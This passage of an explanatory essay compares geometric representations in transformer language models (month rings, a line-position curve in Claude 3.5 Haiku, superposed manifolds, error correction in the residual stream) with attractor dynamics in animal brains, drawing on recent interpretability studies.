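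Khona and Fiete argue that a circuit whose cells have no long memory of their own needs recurrent attractor dynamics for persistent activity and integration. A transformer avoids this requirement by storing vectors from earlier tokens. At the 1,000th token of a text, each layer can use the vectors from the 999 tokens before it, whereas a ring attractor holds only the current heading. The storage this requires grows with the length of the text.

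A transformer that is writing text does have a loop, which runs through the text itself. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and reads it at the next step. This loop passes on little information at each step. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position. But a heading to the nearest degree needs only 8.5 bits, so a model could keep track of its heading by writing it down after every turn, and the written number would not drift.

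*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats this loop as a dynamical system with two basins of attraction, one for a correct answer and one for a hallucinated one. Changing the activations in layer 20 at a single step turned a correct answer into a hallucination in 58–67% of cases, regardless of which step was changed. The opposite change corrected a hallucination in at most 29.2% of cases, and reliable correction required changes over several steps. These results fit two separate stable states of unequal strength better than a continuous set of them. They may not require an attractor in the activations, because once a false statement is in the text, the model processes it again at every later step.

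### A circle from word counts

The fly's ring works because its wiring is nearly the same at every heading. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the rings and curves in language models to a symmetry in the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. For example, April and May appear together more often than April and October.

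Their proof concerns word embeddings, vectors that simple algorithms such as word2vec assign to words on the basis of which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The algorithms choose vectors whose dot products approximate

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)).

This is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less.

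Suppose M is 1 for each season paired with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have these dot products. They lie on a circle in seasonal order, although the algorithm received only word counts.

For the twelve months, each row of the table M is the previous row shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the vectors are then sines and cosines with one, two, three or more cycles per year, like the harmonics of a tuning curve. In Wikipedia, the entries of M shrink roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows. If they shrink by a factor of e every two months, the yearly sine and cosine account for 50% of the variance and the half-yearly pair for 21%. The first two components therefore plot as a circle, and the faster waves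 bend it through further dimensions. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve with similar ripples.

The mathematics that produces a ring of months also produces phantom waves in neurons whose activity wanders independently. The similarity between months is a real property of the text, but it is enough to produce a ring whether or not the model computes with one, so the ring alone is weak evidence of a mechanism.

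The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B after prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The exceptions have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 are similar. "May" is also a verb, which shifts its word vector away from the predicted position, but in Gemma the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

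The circle is also robust. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence counts for every pair of months to the values expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often near some months than others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. By contrast, changing all the weights by 1% badly damaged the networks that Yad and Nabila trained on the fly's wiring. The comparison is a little unfair, because those networks had to hold a state on a ring over time, while word vectors only have to store the ring.

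Brains might also get some of their shapes from experience. Karkada and colleagues suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would produce wave-like codes similar to those of grid cells. But tori appear in ten-day-old rat pups, before they have explored anything, which is evidence that the grid-cell torus does not come from this kind of learning.

### Coordinates with no natural meaning

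A neuron is a separate cell, and its firing rate cannot fall below zero. This limit shapes the brain's manifolds by stopping the bump in a ring attractor from growing without end, and a similar constraint favours hexagonal lattices in networks trained to navigate. In a transformer, values in the residual stream can be positive or negative, and the layers read and write them through matrices. In theory, a researcher could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the output.

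Rotation preserves the distances between points, so a ring keeps its shape and its barcode. But it changes the tuning curves of individual coordinates, because each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. The tuning curve of a single residual-stream coordinate is therefore less meaningful than that of a neuron.

Real transformers depart from the theory that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates have special properties. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates to each coordinate separately. Fernando and Guitchounts found that most units in Llama 3.1 8B kept similar values from one layer to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They consider this unexpected if the coordinates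 are arbitrary, but each layer adds an update to the existing vector, so a randomly chosen direction would also keep much of its value.

The units in a transformer's MLP layers are more like neurons in this respect. These layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so rotating the units would change the result.

### Many curves in one space

The pure grid cells of one module form a population whose activity mostly represents one torus. The residual stream at a single token may hold the word's meaning, its grammatical role, its position in the line and a guess at the next word. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes this as a sum:

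x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η.

Here x is the activation vector, each z is the value of one concept, such as a date, each φ places that value on a curve or surface, and η is everything else. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar sum and define superposition as the case where the manifolds' subspaces need more dimensions in total than the model has. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so if every curve took up six, as Haiku's does, 682 of them would fit in perpendicular subspaces, and any more would have to overlap.

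A transformer's activations can be a sum of points on many curves, so the raw activations do not trace any one of the curves. Two independent rings added together give a torus, and 20 curves can give a cloud with 20 intrinsic dimensions. Persistent homology revealed the ring in the mouse thalamus without data on where the mouse was facing, but it would probably miss a ring representing the months in unsorted activations.

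Researchers average over many texts with the same value of a known variable, or use labelled examples to isolate one curve. Modell's probe searches for functions of a concept that a weighted sum of the activations can predict, then finds the direction in which the activations vary with each function. Modell applied it to Llama 2-7B using the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The resulting curve approximately separated the decades, and steering the activations along it changed the years the model gave for other releases.

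Overlap also complicates experiments that move or delete a curve. Suppose a ring has a radius of 20, and the unit vector for an unrelated feature has a component of length 0.1 in the ring's plane. Moving the state to the opposite side of the ring can then change that feature's reading by 4. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found for one quantity may also hold others. They consider the risk smaller for the character count, which is active at almost every token and so leaves less room for other quantities.

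*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) cautions that when a network packs separate features together in superposition, they can form patterns that look deceptively similar to feature manifolds. For example, small networks that store five unrelated features in two dimensions can place them at the corners of a pentagon. A plot would show five points on a ring, but a point between two corners would not represent anything between those two features.

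Sparse autoencoders have the opposite problem, in that they can hide a real curve. Goodfire found a curve on which words with similar endings lie close together, from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split it among 23 features, and none of their automatic labels, such as 'words beginning with "Hor"', mentioned rhyme.

Brain populations mix variables too, but differently. Grid cells that also respond to head direction fire strongly only when position and heading are both right, which is closer to multiplication than to addition. Addition is not always accurate for language models either. Sarfati and colleagues added movements along their curves for a distribution's mean and width to predict the activations for other combinations of the two, but the predictions did not match the measurements.

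### Noise and interference

A neuron responds to the same stimulus with a different number of spikes each time, and an attractor removes most of this noise. A transformer that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding, so it does not seem to need noise removal, the main benefit of an attractor.

Interference between features in superposition acts like noise, and theory predicts that a network computing with these features must suppress the small errors it causes while letting real features through. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by rotating activations in the second layer of language models and measuring the change near the last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern called an activation plateau, but the effect grew beyond a certain angle.

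They then compared pushes along one candidate feature direction with pushes divided between two. One such direction was the average difference between pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They fitted the rule

a^p + b^p = 1,

where a and b are the sizes of the push along the two directions, each as a fraction of the size that leaves the plateau on its own. If p is 2, only the total size matters. A higher p means that the model reacts less to a mixture than to either direction alone.

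| Directions | Average p in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The effect is small. At p = 2.42, an evenly divided push needs to be only 6% larger than a push in one direction. But the result for matched sentences also held in five other models. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the tested directions turned further from the true ones. The values for language models may therefore be too low, because their candidate directions are inexact.

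Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider another possible explanation, that the layers map small off-manifold changes back onto a manifold. Such a correction would make a transformer more like an attractor network, but it would not require recurrence. Khona and Fiete point out that a few feedforward steps can correct errors, as when a classifier gives similar inputs the same label.

### Access to every unit

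Experiments are much easier in artificial networks than in brains. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without laboratory work. They can also inspect the connections. Gurnee and colleagues could read from the weights how an attention head rotates one curve against another, whereas the wiring behind the rat's torus is still unknown.

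Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using this access to test neuroscience's methods, because there is little evidence that these methods quickly find what they are meant to find. The simulations in which a feedforward chain looked like a line attractor are one such test.

Researchers with access to a model's activations may still not know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without their dictionary of features and made little progress. They later realised they had trained the probes on quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot read Haiku's activations, so they had to look for a similar curve in open models.

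### Transformer curves against the five tests

The table scores the two best-studied examples in the same way as the brain circuits.

| Curve | Shape | Persistence | Return | Wiring | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open curve | Partly, across line widths | Untested | Yes, in the attention weights | Yes, for the next token |
| Days and months, open models | Ring | No, a prompt can rearrange it | Untested on the ring | Unknown, though text statistics explain the shape | Yes, but in jumps from an early layer |

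Transformers have no full equivalent of the persistence seen in brain manifolds. Grid cell activity stays on a torus during sleep, but a transformer has no activity without tokens. The closest test is to change the text the model is reading. In Haiku, activations averaged over passages of many line widths still controlled line breaks in a passage with 50-character lines, although some features responded to particular widths.

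The weekday ring is less stable. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) arranged the days in a random order around a new ring and gave a model long sequences in which each day was next to the previous one on that ring. The first two principal components of the model's representations still reflected the usual week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

*Context Is King* (2026) reports a larger change when the prompt states the new relations. For days, the model's geometry had a similarity of 0.87 to the stated geometry and −0.03 to that of the usual order. For months, the scores were 0.81 and 0.05. Cells in a grid module keep their relations to one another in a new environment, whereas the model's relations between days or months changed with the prompt.

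**Return** after a disturbance is hard to test because attention can keep rereading the text, so the experimenter cannot switch off the outside signal. However, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the trace of a vector added to the residual stream decayed exponentially over the later layers.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes turning one small component of the residual stream almost fully away from its original direction, about an eighth of the way through each model. By the second-to-last layer, the component had recovered to within 1.72° in seven standard dense models. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. In the largest of these, the remaining error reached about 30° on a more varied set of prompts.

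An angle can also shrink without any correction. If a push of length 10 turns a vector of length 10 by 45°, and later layers lengthen the vector to 100 but leave the push at 10, the angle falls to about 6°.

Researchers have found few actual attractors in transformers. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) examined 111 candidate resting directions in four small models. Ninety-one were saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Eleven repelled it and nine attracted it. Most disturbances therefore seem to fade as the activity passes through the layers, without the activity settling into a stable state.

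The fly's wiring holds the bump of activity in place, while Haiku's attention heads build the curve and compare it with another. No part of Haiku's circuit has to keep a count stable over time.

**Movement** along the manifold has only a partial equivalent in transformers. Moving Haiku's count along its curve changes the next token, but Haiku then estimates the count again from the actual text, whereas a ring attractor's bump would stay where the experimenter moved it.
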